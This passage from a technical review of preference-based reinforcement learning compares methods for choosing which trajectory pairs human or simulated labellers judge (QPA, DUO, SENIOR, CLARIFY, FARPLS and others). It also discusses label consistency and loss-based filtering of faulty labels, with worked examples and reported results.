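A less demanding approach draws comparisons from existing recordings. Many agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of trajectories that includes the behaviour of earlier versions of the policy. PEBBLE, the widely used method mentioned earlier, also takes its queries from stored behaviour. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) point out that the chosen segments often show things the current policy would hardly ever do, which they call query-policy misalignment. In their illustration, a robot is struggling to pick up blocks, but the question put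 to the labeller leads to advice about not harming people, which is sound but doesn't help the robot pick up blocks.

In one experiment, a point had to cross a flat square as quickly as possible, and the program could make only eight queries about segments of five steps. When it chose segments at random or by ensemble disagreement, most lay outside the area the current policy was visiting. When it chose recent segments, the agent learned faster. The reward learned from recent segments differed from the true one, but it discouraged detours more strongly, which made it more useful for training.

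Their theoretical argument concerns the Q-function, the agent's estimate of the total future reward after each action. Each step into the future multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, such as 0.99. Suppose that the reward model is wrong by at most ε on average over the current policy's behaviour, and that fitting the Q-function adds an average error of at most α. Then:

Average error of the Q-function ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

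If ε is 0.01, γ is 0.99 and α is 0.5, the limit is 1.5. The formula does not include errors in the reward for other behaviour. However, the limit applies only to the value of what the policy already does. To improve, an agent also has to judge actions it rarely takes.

Hu and colleagues call their remedy query-policy alignment (QPA). It draws random pairs of segments for labelling from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten, while the version of PEBBLE in their tests chose from the last 100. QPA also takes half of the experience that updates the policy from those same recent trajectories. Finally, it cuts 20 pairs of shorter clips from each labelled pair and gives them all the same label.

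The researchers tested QPA on nine simulated tasks, with a simulated labeller and five runs per task. The table covers some of these tasks and gives the average final score, or the success rate for the door-opening task. The last column gives the results for an agent trained on the true reward.

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
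| Cheetah run | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped walk | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid stand | 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |
| Door open | 3,000 | 80% | 84% | 100% |

QPA had the higher average on every task, but results varied greatly between runs. On Quadruped walk, the averages differed by 179, and the standard deviation was about 300 for both methods.

QPA changes three things at once, so the experiment that added only the recent queries to PEBBLE is better evidence of their effect. On three walking and running tasks, the queried segments became much more likely under the current policy, and the agent's performance improved considerably. QPA also beat PEBBLE on Cheetah run when two people from the research team supplied 100 answers.

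With 50 recent trajectories instead of 10, QPA lost its advantage on a task where a four-legged robot has to run. But if there are very few, the two segments in a pair may be too similar for the answer to be informative.

### How DUO chooses queries

Age is only a rough guide to relevance, because an old trajectory may still resemble what the agent does now. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, measure the resemblance directly. Their method's name stands for diverse, uncertain and on-policy, where "on-policy" describes behaviour that the current policy would produce. It has five steps:

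1. Calculate how probable each stored trajectory is under the current policy, and sample from the more probable ones.
2. Cut random segments from these trajectories and pair them.
3. Drop every pair for which all the reward models in the ensemble favour the same segment.
4. Rank the remaining pairs by how far apart the ensemble's predictions are, and keep the highest.
5. Group these by their predicted differences in reward, and ask one query from each group.

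**Sampling by probability.** The score of a trajectory with T steps is the sum of the log-probabilities that the current policy gives to its actions:

O = log π(a₀ | s₀) + log π(a₁ | s₁) + … + log π(a_T₋₁ | s_T₋₁)

The program converts the scores to z-scores, replaces negative z-scores with zero, and samples trajectories in proportion to the resulting values. Suppose four trajectories score −100, −120, −140 and −200. Their mean is −140 and their standard deviation is about 37, so their z-scores are 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60. The program picks the first trajectory two-thirds of the time, the second one-third of the time, and the others never.

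The cut-off depends on the other trajectories in the buffer. Without the trajectory that scores −200, the mean would rise to −120 and the program could pick only the first trajectory. A few very improbable trajectories can therefore make moderately old behaviour eligible again.

**Dropping pairs the networks agree on and ranking the rest by width.** DUO normally uses three reward networks. If they predict that the labeller will choose segment A with probabilities of 0.55, 0.7 and 0.9, all three favour A, so DUO drops the pair. If the predictions are 0.45, 0.6 and 0.9, one network favours segment B, so DUO keeps the pair. It ranks the pairs it keeps by width, which is the highest prediction minus the lowest, or 0.45 for this pair.

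The first filter removes predictions of 0.51, 0.75 and 0.99, despite their width of 0.48, because the networks agree on the winner. Predictions of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 pass that filter but rank near the bottom because their width is only 0.02. The width therefore measures epistemic uncertainty, as variance and mutual information do.

Feng and colleagues prefer the width because the other measures may need a large ensemble to be accurate. With three networks, the middle prediction doesn't affect the width. Predictions of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 have the same width as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so one badly trained network can cause a query to be ranked first.

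**Clustering by reward differences.** For each pair, the program predicts the reward at every step of both segments and subtracts one list from the other. Suppose that three pairs of four-step segments give these differences:

| Query | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| R | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The model predicts a close result for P, Q and R. P and Q are nearly the same question because one segment starts worse and ends better in both, and their mean squared difference is only 0.01. R has a different pattern, and its mean squared difference from P is 2.

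The feature differences that Biyik and colleagues used have one value per feature, combined across all steps. DUO's lists instead have one number per step, which combines everything that affects the reward, so DUO doesn't need hand-written features. Feng and colleagues also argue that many trajectories look different but are about equally bad, so a method that compared positions and movements could fill a batch with varied failures.

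They acknowledge that the lists may not capture some features. A stumble and a collision look identical if the model predicts the same loss of reward at the same moments, so the program might include only one of them in its questions. The risk is greatest early in training, when the predictions are least reliable.

**Setting the number of questions.** DUO groups the lists into k clusters with k-means and asks the query nearest each centre. It chooses k with the elbow method. The usual version runs k-means for increasing values of k and records the total squared distance from the points to their centres. This total falls as k rises, and the method picks the k after which it falls much more slowly.

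An outlier can affect this choice, as the seven invented queries from the previous section show. Their lowest possible totals for one to four clusters are 39.0, 1.7, 0.08 and 0.04. The curve bends most sharply at two clusters, even though the queries form two ordinary groups and one outlier. The outlier is so far away that separating the two ordinary groups hardly changes the curve.

### How DUO performed

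Feng and colleagues compared DUO with PEBBLE and four methods built on it: QPA; SURF, which uses the reward model's confident predictions to label extra pairs; RUNE, which rewards the agent for exploring where the ensemble is uncertain; and MRN, which adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's Q-function fits the labelled preferences. They used seven simulated tasks, with five runs per task and a simulated labeller.

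| Task | Query budget | Result for DUO |
|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 200 | Best final performance |
| Cheetah run | 200 | Slightly behind QPA |
| Quadruped walk | 1,000 | Best, and close to training on the true reward |
| Sweep into | 10,000 | Best |
| Drawer open | 4,000 | Best |
| Door open | 4,000 or 5,000 | Level with the others at the end, but learned faster |
| Window open | 400 | Best |

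On Door open, DUO needed about 2,760 queries, while the other methods used almost their whole budget. The paper gives that budget as 5,000 queries in the text and 4,000 on the graph, so DUO used about 45% or 31% fewer queries than the budget allowed.

DUO's clustering step reduces the number of queries in many batches, so the same budget lasts longer into training. This could explain some of its advantage, because later answers concern a better policy. To test this, the researchers spread the other methods' queries over a similar period on Quadruped walk. All of them improved, but DUO still did best. Some of the benefit of clustering may therefore come from spreading queries over more of training, which a designer could do without clustering.

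The researchers also tried five kinds of flawed simulated labeller. On Quadruped walk and Walker walk, DUO did better than nearly all the other methods, but QPA did slightly better than DUO when the labeller sometimes gave the wrong answer at random. QPA also trains the policy differently and reuses each answer, so we can't tell from this result or the one on Cheetah run whether recency or probability is the better test of relevance.

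In an ablation that removed one part of the method at a time, DUO did worse without on-policy sampling, the uncertainty step or the diversity step. It still outperformed most of the other methods on Quadruped walk and Drawer open with half the budget.

In the test with a real labeller, one person who already knew the task answered 150 queries for PEBBLE and 150 for DUO, to teach a simulated four-legged robot to stand and wave its right hind leg. In ten trials after training, the robot succeeded every time with DUO and could hardly stand with PEBBLE. The ten trials tested the same trained behaviour, so they show that it was reliable, but not that another person or another training run would get the same result.

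### Choosing segments by motion and stage

A recent segment may still show nothing useful. A robot arm that has barely moved for two seconds can produce an uncertain prediction, but the answer will teach it little about how to open a door. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, therefore select segments by the distribution of motion in them:

1. Draw random pairs of segments from the replay buffer.
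2. Estimate how densely the gripper's positions are packed in each segment. If the gripper stays near one spot, the density is high. Keep the 30% of pairs with the lowest total density.
3. Find the main direction of movement in each remaining segment, and choose the pairs whose directions differ most.

The second step uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each recorded position and adds the curves together. The third uses principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the positions vary most. That line has no forward or backward direction, so the method cannot reliably distinguish an arm reaching for a handle from one retreating along the same path.

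SENIOR also changes how the agent explores. It gives a bonus for reaching positions that are common in the preference data but that the agent has seldom visited, and the bonus shrinks as training continues. On six simulated manipulation tasks, these were the average success rates after a million steps:

| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| SENIOR added to MRN | 97% |
| SENIOR added to PEBBLE | 86% |
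| RUNE added to MRN | 70% |
| RUNE | 60% |
| MRN | 54% |
| PEBBLE | 53% |
| QPA | 53% |

The selection rule and the exploration bonus each beat plain MRN on its own, and the combination learned fastest. Selection contributed most on Door lock, while exploration did well on Handle press. In 20 attempts per task on a real robot arm, the policies trained with SENIOR opened a door 85% of the time and a box 90% of the time, while the next best method reached 55% on each task. A program supplied the preferences for training, so these results do not show whether people find the chosen pairs easier to judge.

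QPA's low score weakens the case for recent queries. It beat PEBBLE on Door lock and Handle press but did much worse on Window close (26% against 60%) and Door unlock (28% against 52%). Hu and colleagues had found QPA ahead on Door unlock (80% against 74%). They used 2,000 queries for that task, while Ni and colleagues used 1,000, which may explain some of the difference. Results from five runs of such variable methods can also differ by chance.

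Two recent segments can also be a poor match because they come from different stages of a task. In *STAIR*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of clips of a robot opening a window, and they tended to prefer clips from later in the task. The agent learns little about how to reach from a preference for a clip of pulling over a clip of reaching. If the stage alone decides such comparisons, the number of extra queries that ordinary selection needs grows, in the worst case, with the square of the number of stages.

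The method learns how easily the current policy gets from one state to another, and treats states that are hard to reach from each other as different stages. It favours pairs from the same stage. It updates its estimates as the policy changes, because stages learned from a weak early policy may not suit a better one. In simulation, it outperformed other methods on tasks with several stages and was competitive on tasks with only one.

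### When the policy is stuck

Suppose a robot arm has learned to wave near a door without touching the handle. None of its recent trajectories show the door opening, so labellers can compare only attempts that miss the handle. Their answers may still help by favouring the attempt that came closest. But if all the attempts are about equally bad, or if the arm would have to back away before it could grasp the handle, labellers may keep seeing the same poor behaviour.

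In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) call the underlying problem policy bias. Each version of a policy usually starts training from the previous one, so its behaviour and the new queries stay similar. They studied a simulated four-legged robot that had to learn a target body height and tilt. A method that took both trajectories in each query from one gradually updated policy explored only behaviour close to what it had already learned. It did worse than theirs even when the simulated labeller could tell every pair apart.

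To fix this, they train a new policy from scratch after each update of the reward model and compare its behaviour with that of earlier policies. The new policy also earns a bonus for behaviour that a labeller could distinguish from theirs. Both parts helped. In the hardest of three settings, the version without the bonus needed more than three times as many queries as the full method, and the single-policy method did not reach the target within 2,000 queries.

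In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse language models trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They define coverage as how well the current policy's answers represent what the ideal policy would produce. If each batch of comparisons is large enough, the updated policy has better coverage, so the next batch is more informative.

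Let C be the batch size that this requires and ε the acceptable error. Ignoring constants, reaching that error takes about C × ln(1/ε) labels with comparisons from the improving policy, but at least C/ε² in the worst case with comparisons from the starting policy alone. For an ε of 0.1, these come to about 2.3C and 100C labels. But C can grow exponentially with the distance between the starting policy and the ideal one. If the starting policy almost never produces a good answer, the first useful batch may be too large to collect. The proof also assumes a simple class of policies and a labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

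Hu and colleagues respond to the worry about stuck policies by arguing that the agent should try new actions while the queries should come from its recent behaviour. Performance fell when they took 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole replay buffer instead. It also fell when they removed the part of the learning algorithm that rewards varied actions, which suggests that QPA depends on the agent exploring well. QPA builds on PEBBLE, in which the agent also seeks out varied states before anyone answers a query.

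The test with the whole buffer is inconclusive because a replay buffer contains only what the agent has already done, much of it under earlier and usually worse policies. Comparing old failures may waste labels even if comparing new and better behaviour would help.

Several methods supply such behaviour. Lindner and colleagues can take queries from their candidate policies, including ones the agent is not currently following. The random exploration in Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' algorithm can also produce new behaviour. Kim and colleagues propose a mixture that includes comparisons chosen in advance to cover all the features. They prove that it needs only two rounds and that the number of labels no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage.

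An agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings cannot generate new ones. For this case, *OPRIDE* (2026) uses disagreement between estimates of future reward to select the queries that should reveal most about the best policy. Like the method of Lindner and colleagues, it looks for behaviour that might be optimal, so a poor current policy does not limit the choice of queries. The queries can still cover only recorded behaviour.

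Concentrating on one agent's behaviour is also a drawback if other agents will use the reward model later. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method aims for a good policy in a single environment and may not produce a reward model that works well elsewhere. For example, a robot learning on a flat floor might need no answers about stairs, so its reward model could work poorly in a house with two storeys.

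## Comparisons that people can answer reliably

A comparison drawn from the agent's current behaviour helps only if the labeller can tell which segment is better. A query's answerability is the chance that the labeller gives a definite answer that matches their preference. Researchers measure it by how often labellers answer instead of skipping the query and, if a true reward exists to check against, how often their answers are correct. Selecting queries by uncertainty can lower both rates, because people often cannot judge the pairs whose results the reward model cannot predict.

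### Why uncertain pairs are often hard ones

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, answers approach a coin flip as the gap between the two scores shrinks. Suppose an ensemble has three members, and their estimates of every gap are too low by 0.5, exactly right, and too high by 0.5:

| True gap in score | Chance that the labeller picks the better segment | Ensemble predictions | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
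| 3 | 95% | 0.92, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.82, 0.88, 0.92 | 0.0019 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.62, 0.73, 0.82 | 0.0064 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.50, 0.62, 0.73 | 0.0089 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.38, 0.50, 0.62 | 0.0100 |

The members make the same errors on every pair, but these errors spread the predictions furthest apart at the tie, because the formula is steepest where the scores are equal. A rule that picks the pair with the highest variance would therefore choose the tie. So would a rule that picks the highest mutual information, which is 0.029 bits for the tie and 0.013 bits for the pair with a gap of 2. Mutual information is zero when every member predicts a tie, but here the members' predictions differ on which segment is better.

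Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) derive a general version of this result for ensemble variance in *S-EPOA*. They also asked people to watch pairs of clips and choose the one that better followed an instruction, such as running as fast as possible. People chose the clip with the higher true reward less often when the two clips' true rewards were closer.

The derivation assumes that the ensemble's uncertainty is the same for every pair, but its members may disagree widely about behaviour that hasn't been labelled. Suppose one robot arm moves fast and passes close to a glass, while another moves slowly and stays clear of it. The members might estimate the gap as −3, 0 and 3, because the labels so far don't show whether the user cares more about speed or safety. The user knows and can answer easily, so the query is both informative and answerable. However, these large disagreements tend to disappear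 as answers come in, and the pairs that remain uncertain are increasingly those with small gaps. The conflict between choosing informative queries and choosing answerable ones therefore probably gets worse as training goes on.

### How people rated the questions

Bıyık and colleagues also used the *Asking Easy Questions* user study to test whether people notice the difference between questions chosen by volume removal and by mutual information. The 15 people mentioned earlier judged simulated driving and tossing, and another 12 answered questions about Fetch, a real one-armed robot. The researchers first asked everyone to rank the task's features, to encourage consistent preferences. The questions came in random order, and people did not know which rule had chosen each one.

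After each question, people rated how easy it had been from 1 to 7 and said whether they could tell the two options apart. They found the mutual-information questions significantly easier than the volume-removal questions on all three tasks. Volume removal produced several pairs that people could not tell apart, which mutual information largely avoided. This difference was significant for driving and tossing but not for Fetch.

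The study did not test random questions, and volume removal is a weak baseline because it gives its highest score to pairs of identical trajectories. In the researchers' simulations, which did include random questions, mutual information led to many fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially early on, but only slightly fewer than random choice. Its main benefit for labellers may be that it doesn't make the questions harder than random ones.

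### Scoring a query for both qualities

Another approach is to estimate answerability separately and include it in the score. S-EPOA does this with skills, which are distinct ways of behaving that the agent learns before anyone answers a query. A network predicts the reward of each skill, and the program scores a pair by:

Score = (1 + difference in predicted reward) × (1 + ensemble variance)

The program scales both quantities to between 0 and 1, adds 1 to each, and multiplies the results. A pair with a difference of 0.9 and a variance of 0.3 scores 1.9 × 1.3 = 2.47, while a pair with a difference of 0.1 and a variance of 0.9 scores 1.1 × 1.9 = 2.09. Because the program adds 1 to each quantity, a pair can still score fairly high when its two skills look equally good.

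Mu and colleagues tested the rule with a simulated labeller that answered at random when two trajectories had similar total rewards. On a running task with a two-legged walker, the labeller could distinguish 46% of the pairs chosen by S-EPOA, against 24% of those chosen by ensemble variance. On two tasks with a four-legged robot, the difference was only two or three percentage points. S-EPOA also learned faster than other methods when the labeller made no mistakes, so avoiding wrong answers can't be the only reason for its faster learning. Learning skills in advance gave a large boost by itself.

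Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, let a program learn which pairs are answerable. Their labeller is a vision-language model, which may decline to answer if it sees no clear difference. To find out when this happens, they took two frames from one recording of a task and asked five such models which frame showed more progress. The averages were:

| Frames between the two images | Declined to answer | Correct when answering |
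|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 76% | 62% |
| 6–10 | 71% | 85% |
| 11–20 | 67% | 97% |
| 21–30 | 48% | 99% |
| 31 or more | 28% | 99.7% |

SPEAR trains a small network on the labeller's past responses to predict how likely they are to answer a query, and multiplies this probability by the query's mutual information. A query with 0.3 bits of mutual information and a 20% chance of an answer scores 0.06, so it ranks below one with 0.1 bits and a 90% chance, which scores 0.09. The network uses visual features rather than the predicted gap in reward. This matters because a gripper that has just closed on a handle may look almost the same as one that has just missed it, even though the first is much closer to success.

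Wu and colleagues compared SPEAR with random selection of pairs on a drawer-opening task. SPEAR needed 960 queries to reach a 30% success rate, and the labeller declined 29.6% of them. Random selection needed 1,640, of which the labeller declined 55.5%. That left 676 usable answers for SPEAR and 729 for random selection. Each usable answer was therefore only slightly more valuable with SPEAR, which needed fewer queries mainly because the labeller could answer a larger share of them.

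The researchers also tested the two parts of the score on the same task:

| How the program chose queries | Final success rate |
|---|---|
| At random | 14% |
| By mutual information alone | 21% |
| By predicted answerability alone | 70% |
| By the product of the two | 81% |

This test replaced the vision-language model with a program that declined or made mistakes more often when the two true rewards were close. The experiment therefore assumed the conflict it was meant to overcome, and people may not decline as often as these models. But it does show that mutual information can fail when a labeller often declines, because the formula assumes that every comparison gets an answer.

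### How CLARIFY learns from skipped queries

Both methods need an agent that can produce new behaviour. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead works with a fixed set of recordings. It treats skipped queries as information about which segments look alike to the labeller, and uses this information to train an embedding that represents each segment as 16 numbers.

Two losses shape the embedding. The ambiguity loss pushes apart the two segments of each answered query and pulls together those of each skipped query:

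Ambiguity loss = average distance in skipped pairs − average distance in answered pairs

If the average distance is 1 for skipped pairs and 3 for answered ones, the loss is −2. Training lowers the loss further by widening the difference between the two averages.

This loss ignores which segment the labeller preferred. With few answers, it can overfit, and it may also collapse all the segments in skipped pairs onto the same point. The quadrilateral loss counteracts this by taking two answered queries at a time. If the labeller preferred G₁ to B₁ and G₂ to B₂, the loss is:

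Quadrilateral loss = d(G₁, G₂) + d(B₁, B₂) − d(G₁, B₂) − d(G₂, B₁)

The distance between two embeddings is d. Suppose G₁, G₂, B₁ and B₂ lie on a line at 4, 3, 1 and 0. The loss is then 1 + 1 − 4 − 2 = −4, which is low because the preferred segments are close to each other and far from the rejected ones. A thousand answered queries can be paired in 499,500 ways, which makes overfitting less likely.

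CLARIFY then chooses queries by rejection sampling, which means drawing candidates at random and keeping some more often than others:

1. Sort past queries by the distance between their two segments, and find what share of the queries at each distance the labeller answered.
2. Give each distance a weight that increases with this share.
3. Draw new pairs and keep them in proportion to the weights.
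4. From the pairs that remain, ask those about which the ensemble disagrees most.

The weight is the average of two numbers. Let c be the share of queries that the labeller answered at a given distance. One number is c − (1 − c), or zero if that is negative, and the other is c / (1 − c). The program scales each so that it adds up to 1 across all distances. Suppose there are three groups of distances:

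| Distance | Share of candidates | Share answered in the past | Weight | Share after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% | 20% | 0.02 | 8% |
| Medium | 30% | 60% | 0.26 | 47% |
| Long | 10% | 80% | 0.72 | 45% |

The expected share of answerable queries rises from 38% to 66%. The method keeps some medium and short distances because always picking the distance with the best record seems to produce repetitive queries. When Mu and colleagues always picked that distance, the success rate on a task called Sweep into fell from 68% to 49%.

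### Results with imperfect and human labellers

The researchers tested CLARIFY on nine simulated tasks, using a program that skipped any query whose two segments had similar true rewards. At the lower of two skip settings, CLARIFY had the highest result on all nine tasks. At the higher setting, it led on eight and came within a percentage point of the best method on the ninth. Each result is an average over six runs, and some of the leads were small.

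At the lower setting, they also counted how many of the chosen queries the simulated labeller could answer:

| Task | CLARIFY | Basic reward model | OPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial | 76% | 47% | 32% |
| Hammering | 63% | 50% | 13% |
| Sweeping an object into a target | 69% | 37% | 26% |
| Walking | 47% | 36% | 16% |

OPRL chooses the pairs its ensemble disagrees about most, and it had the lowest share on every task, as the theory in *S-EPOA* would predict. CLARIFY also uses disagreement, but only after removing most of the pairs that look ambiguous.

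For the walking task, people then gave 100 answers in each of three runs per method. They could judge 63% of CLARIFY's queries and 53% of OPRL's. Their answers matched the true reward 87% of the time with CLARIFY and 67% with OPRL. Every 100 queries shown therefore produced about 55 correct answers and 8 wrong ones with CLARIFY, compared with 36 correct and 18 wrong with OPRL. The average reward was 421 for policies trained with CLARIFY and 266 for those trained with OPRL.

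The labellers were the authors, who knew the tasks and followed written instructions to judge stability first, then movement, then posture, which are the components of the true reward. Other people might find both sets of queries harder. Still, this is one of the few experiments to connect easier queries with more accurate human answers and a better policy.

An embedding based on skips can also represent two different kinds of skipped pair the same way. A labeller may skip two clips because they look the same, or because one is fast and rough, the other is slow and smooth, and neither seems better. CLARIFY pulls the clips together in both cases, although the second pair could reveal a lot about how the labeller weighs speed against smoothness.

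### What the FARPLS researchers learned from 12 people

Labellers can also get better at answering, which selection by score gap ignores. Before designing FARPLS, Lyu and colleagues studied how people compare robot videos in a plain interface. They grouped recordings of the can-moving task with k-means and chose nine representative ones, which make 36 pairs. Twelve people aged 19 to 28, most of them unfamiliar with robotics, labelled all 36 pairs in random order, taking 15 minutes on average. The participants then watched a recording of their screen, explained their choices and answered interview questions.

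Eight of the 12 people knew too little about the robot to settle on criteria that would cover new situations. One man first treated a knocked-over can as a serious failure because he assumed the robot could not grasp it. After seeing the robot grasp it, he gave collisions less importance. Others could not judge whether a path was long because they did not know how long paths usually were. People also missed details, such as a light collision between a can and the table, and could not see contact force.

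Some were tired or bored even after this short session, and one called it "incredibly tedious". Many kept asking how many pairs were left.

These people were already comparing cluster representatives, so choosing varied trajectories did not prevent the problems. The random order may have contributed, because someone could see a close pair before learning what the robot usually did.

FARPLS begins with pairs in which both trajectories come from unseen clusters, so five pairs would cover ten clusters. It then chooses among the pairs that the fewest people have labelled, ranking a pair higher if its trajectories are far apart, if the labeller has seen few pairs from the same two clusters, or if earlier labellers disagreed about it. Similar pairs therefore tend to come later, although the disagreement rule can bring some hard ones forward.

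### The study with 42 people

For the main study, Lyu and colleagues selected 30 trajectories, which make 435 pairs. They randomly assigned 21 people to FARPLS and 21 to a plain interface with two videos and a progress bar. Each person labelled 105 different pairs, plus ten repeats to check consistency. Every pair received about five labels from each group.

| Average result | Plain interface | FARPLS |
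|---|---|---|
| Share of repeated pairs with the same answer | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Ease of forming criteria (1 to 7) | 4.67 | 5.62 |
| Boredom (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.19 |
| Confidence in their labels (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |

All the differences except the one in confidence were statistically significant. The gain in consistency was one more matching answer in ten, and labelling took 39% longer. FARPLS users did not report a higher mental load.

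People were poor judges of their own labels. The plain group was almost as confident as the FARPLS group despite being less consistent. In interviews, 18 of its 21 members said they had overlooked power use, and 14 said they had overlooked contact force.

The study cannot show how much clustering contributed. FARPLS changed the choice and order of the pairs, added buttons that jump to key moments, displayed charts of unusual features and gave feedback after each repeated pair. The plain interface had none of these. Any one of them could account for the improvement, and the researchers plan to test the components of their ordering rule separately in future work. FARPLS users rated the ordering 6.24 out of 7 for helping them form criteria, but they had not tried any other order.

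Clustering did not reduce the number of labels either. Everyone labelled 105 different pairs, and the ordering rule affected only which pairs a FARPLS user saw and when.

### Telling labellers what to look at

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, tested the choice of queries separately from the help given to labellers. Twelve people taught a simulated robot arm to carry a mug of coffee. The demonstrations the robot had already learned from left one feature unclear, such as how far to stay from a laptop. Each person tried four versions, which combined two types of query with two levels of help. The queries either focused on the unclear feature or came from a standard rule. The robot either named the feature and asked the person to concentrate on it, or gave no explanation.

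After ten queries, better query selection and the explanation had each significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. The explanation also made queries easier to answer and reduced the workload, while the selection rule had no effect on workload. An explanation can therefore make the same pairs easier to compare and people's answers more useful.

However, the researchers told participants what the robot should do, and the explanations always named the right feature. In practice, the system would have to work out which feature was unclear and could get it wrong. In simulations with a single unclear feature, the learned reward improved quickly and then got worse, because answers focused on that feature no longer showed how to balance it against the others. One participant also wasn't sure how much priority to give the feature in the explanation.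 When participants ranked the four versions, they showed no significant preference for those with explanations.

### Consistency as a measure of label quality

Researchers often use consistency to measure label quality because personal preferences have no answer key. If a labeller has two options and picks the one they prefer with probability p, they will give the same answer twice with probability:

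Consistency = p² + (1 − p)²

A consistency of 0.79 corresponds to a p of about 0.88, and 0.89 to about 0.94. This assumes that all pairs are equally hard and that people don't remember their first answer. Someone who guessed every time would still have a consistency of 0.5.

A labeller can give perfectly consistent answers that are wrong. Someone who cares most about gentle handling, but always picks the shorter video because they can't see contact force, would get a consistency score of 1. The charts in FARPLS could also raise consistency without making answers more accurate, since they highlight the same features each time a pair appears. People who relied on them would repeat their answers even if those features mattered little to them. A score can also fall when a labeller's judgement improves, as might have happened to the man who became better informed and changed his mind about knocked-over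 cans.

Lyu and colleagues had too few labels to train a reward model, so it is unknown whether the extra consistency would have led to a better robot.

The time between repeats also matters, because people may remember choices they made minutes earlier. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of language-model answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, but in only 59% of those where they had originally called one answer only slightly better, which is not far above chance. Weak preferences were the least stable here too, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, although the task was very different from judging robot videos.

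Careless labellers account for only some of the unreliable labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines two public datasets in which people scored answers from language models. It counts a person as inconsistent when their scores for closely similar prompts and answers differ by at least 15 points, and finds that the typical labeller was routinely inconsistent. Some of these differences may be justified, since the examples were similar but not identical. But if most people are inconsistent some of the time, removing the least reliable labellers will leave many doubtful labels in the data.

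## Filtering comparisons after they have been labelled

Deleting a faulty answer removes one label and leaves both trajectories in the pool, so someone can compare them again, whereas deleting a faulty trajectory from a pool of 1,000 removes all 999 pairs that contain it. But faulty answers are harder to identify, because sensor logs can expose a corrupted recording but can't show what a labeller actually preferred. A filter can only compare an answer with the same person's other answers, other people's answers, or the predictions of a model trained on such answers.

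### Four causes of a surprising answer

Suppose a reward model predicts that a labeller will prefer A with probability 0.95, and the labeller chooses B. The loss on this label is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, compared with 0.05 if the labeller had chosen A. The high loss shows that the label and the model disagree, but not why:

| Cause | Example | If the same person sees the pair again | Suitable response |
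|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The labeller presses the wrong key | Probably chooses A | Correct or drop the label |
| Hard pair | The clips are nearly equal and the model is overconfident | Could choose either | Keep the label as weak evidence |
| Different values | The labeller wants smooth movement, while most others want speed | Chooses B | Keep it and model the difference |
| Wrong reward model | The model has never learned that collisions are bad | Chooses B | Keep it and retrain |

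Dropping a label clearly helps only when the annotator chose the wrong response by accident. If the reward model is wrong, dropping the label removes evidence that could correct it.

Unexpected labels are also more common for some pairs than for others. *CleanRM* (2026) contrasts two kinds of pair. Nearly everyone rejects an answer that breaks an explicit instruction, but reasonable people can disagree when one answer is more practical and the other more sympathetic. A filter that assumes the same error rate for every pair will therefore misjudge both kinds.

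### Asking the same question again

The most direct check is to repeat a query, as FARPLS does. Someone who chooses the wrong clip 10% of the time will contradict themselves on 18% of repeated queries. When two answers conflict, a third can settle which one was wrong. The majority of three answers is wrong only 2.8% of the time, but collecting them triples the labelling work.

Repetition helps much less with hard pairs. If the labeller picks the better clip only 55% of the time, the majority of three labels is right 57% of the time. The check also relies on mistakes being independent, so it misses any that a labeller makes consistently.

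### How RIME filters labels by their loss

A cheaper check uses the loss on each label and needs no extra answers. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label whose loss stays high while the others fall is suspect. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, built a filter for simulated robot tasks on this idea. At each update of the reward model, it works as follows:

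1. Find ρ, the highest loss among the labels that the filter trusted in the last update.
2. Calculate a threshold: −ln ρ + 0.5ρ + βs. Here s is the standard deviation of the losses, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training.
3. Train on the labels whose loss is below the threshold.
4. Flip any label whose loss is above 3 ln 10, or about 6.9, and train on the flipped version.
5. Leave out the labels in between. They can return in a later update.

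The first two terms come from a short proof. If no correct label has a loss above ρ, the model gives every correct answer a probability of at least exp(−ρ). Every wrong answer then has a probability of at most 1 − exp(−ρ), so a wrong label has a loss of at least −ln(1 − exp(−ρ)), which is roughly −ln ρ + 0.5ρ. If ρ is 0.2, wrong labels have losses of at least 1.71.

The third term adds tolerance, because the agent keeps producing new behaviour on which even correct labels may have high losses. If s is 0.4, the threshold starts at 2.91 and falls to 2.11, so the filter at first drops labels to which the model assigns a probability below 5%, and later those below 12%. It flips a label only if the model assigns it a probability below 0.1%.

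The proof assumes that the model can predict correct labels confidently, which is impossible for a near tie. If the trusted labels include a tie with a loss of 0.69, the first two terms add up to only 0.71. Without the tolerance term, the filter would drop almost every answer with a predicted probability below 0.5.

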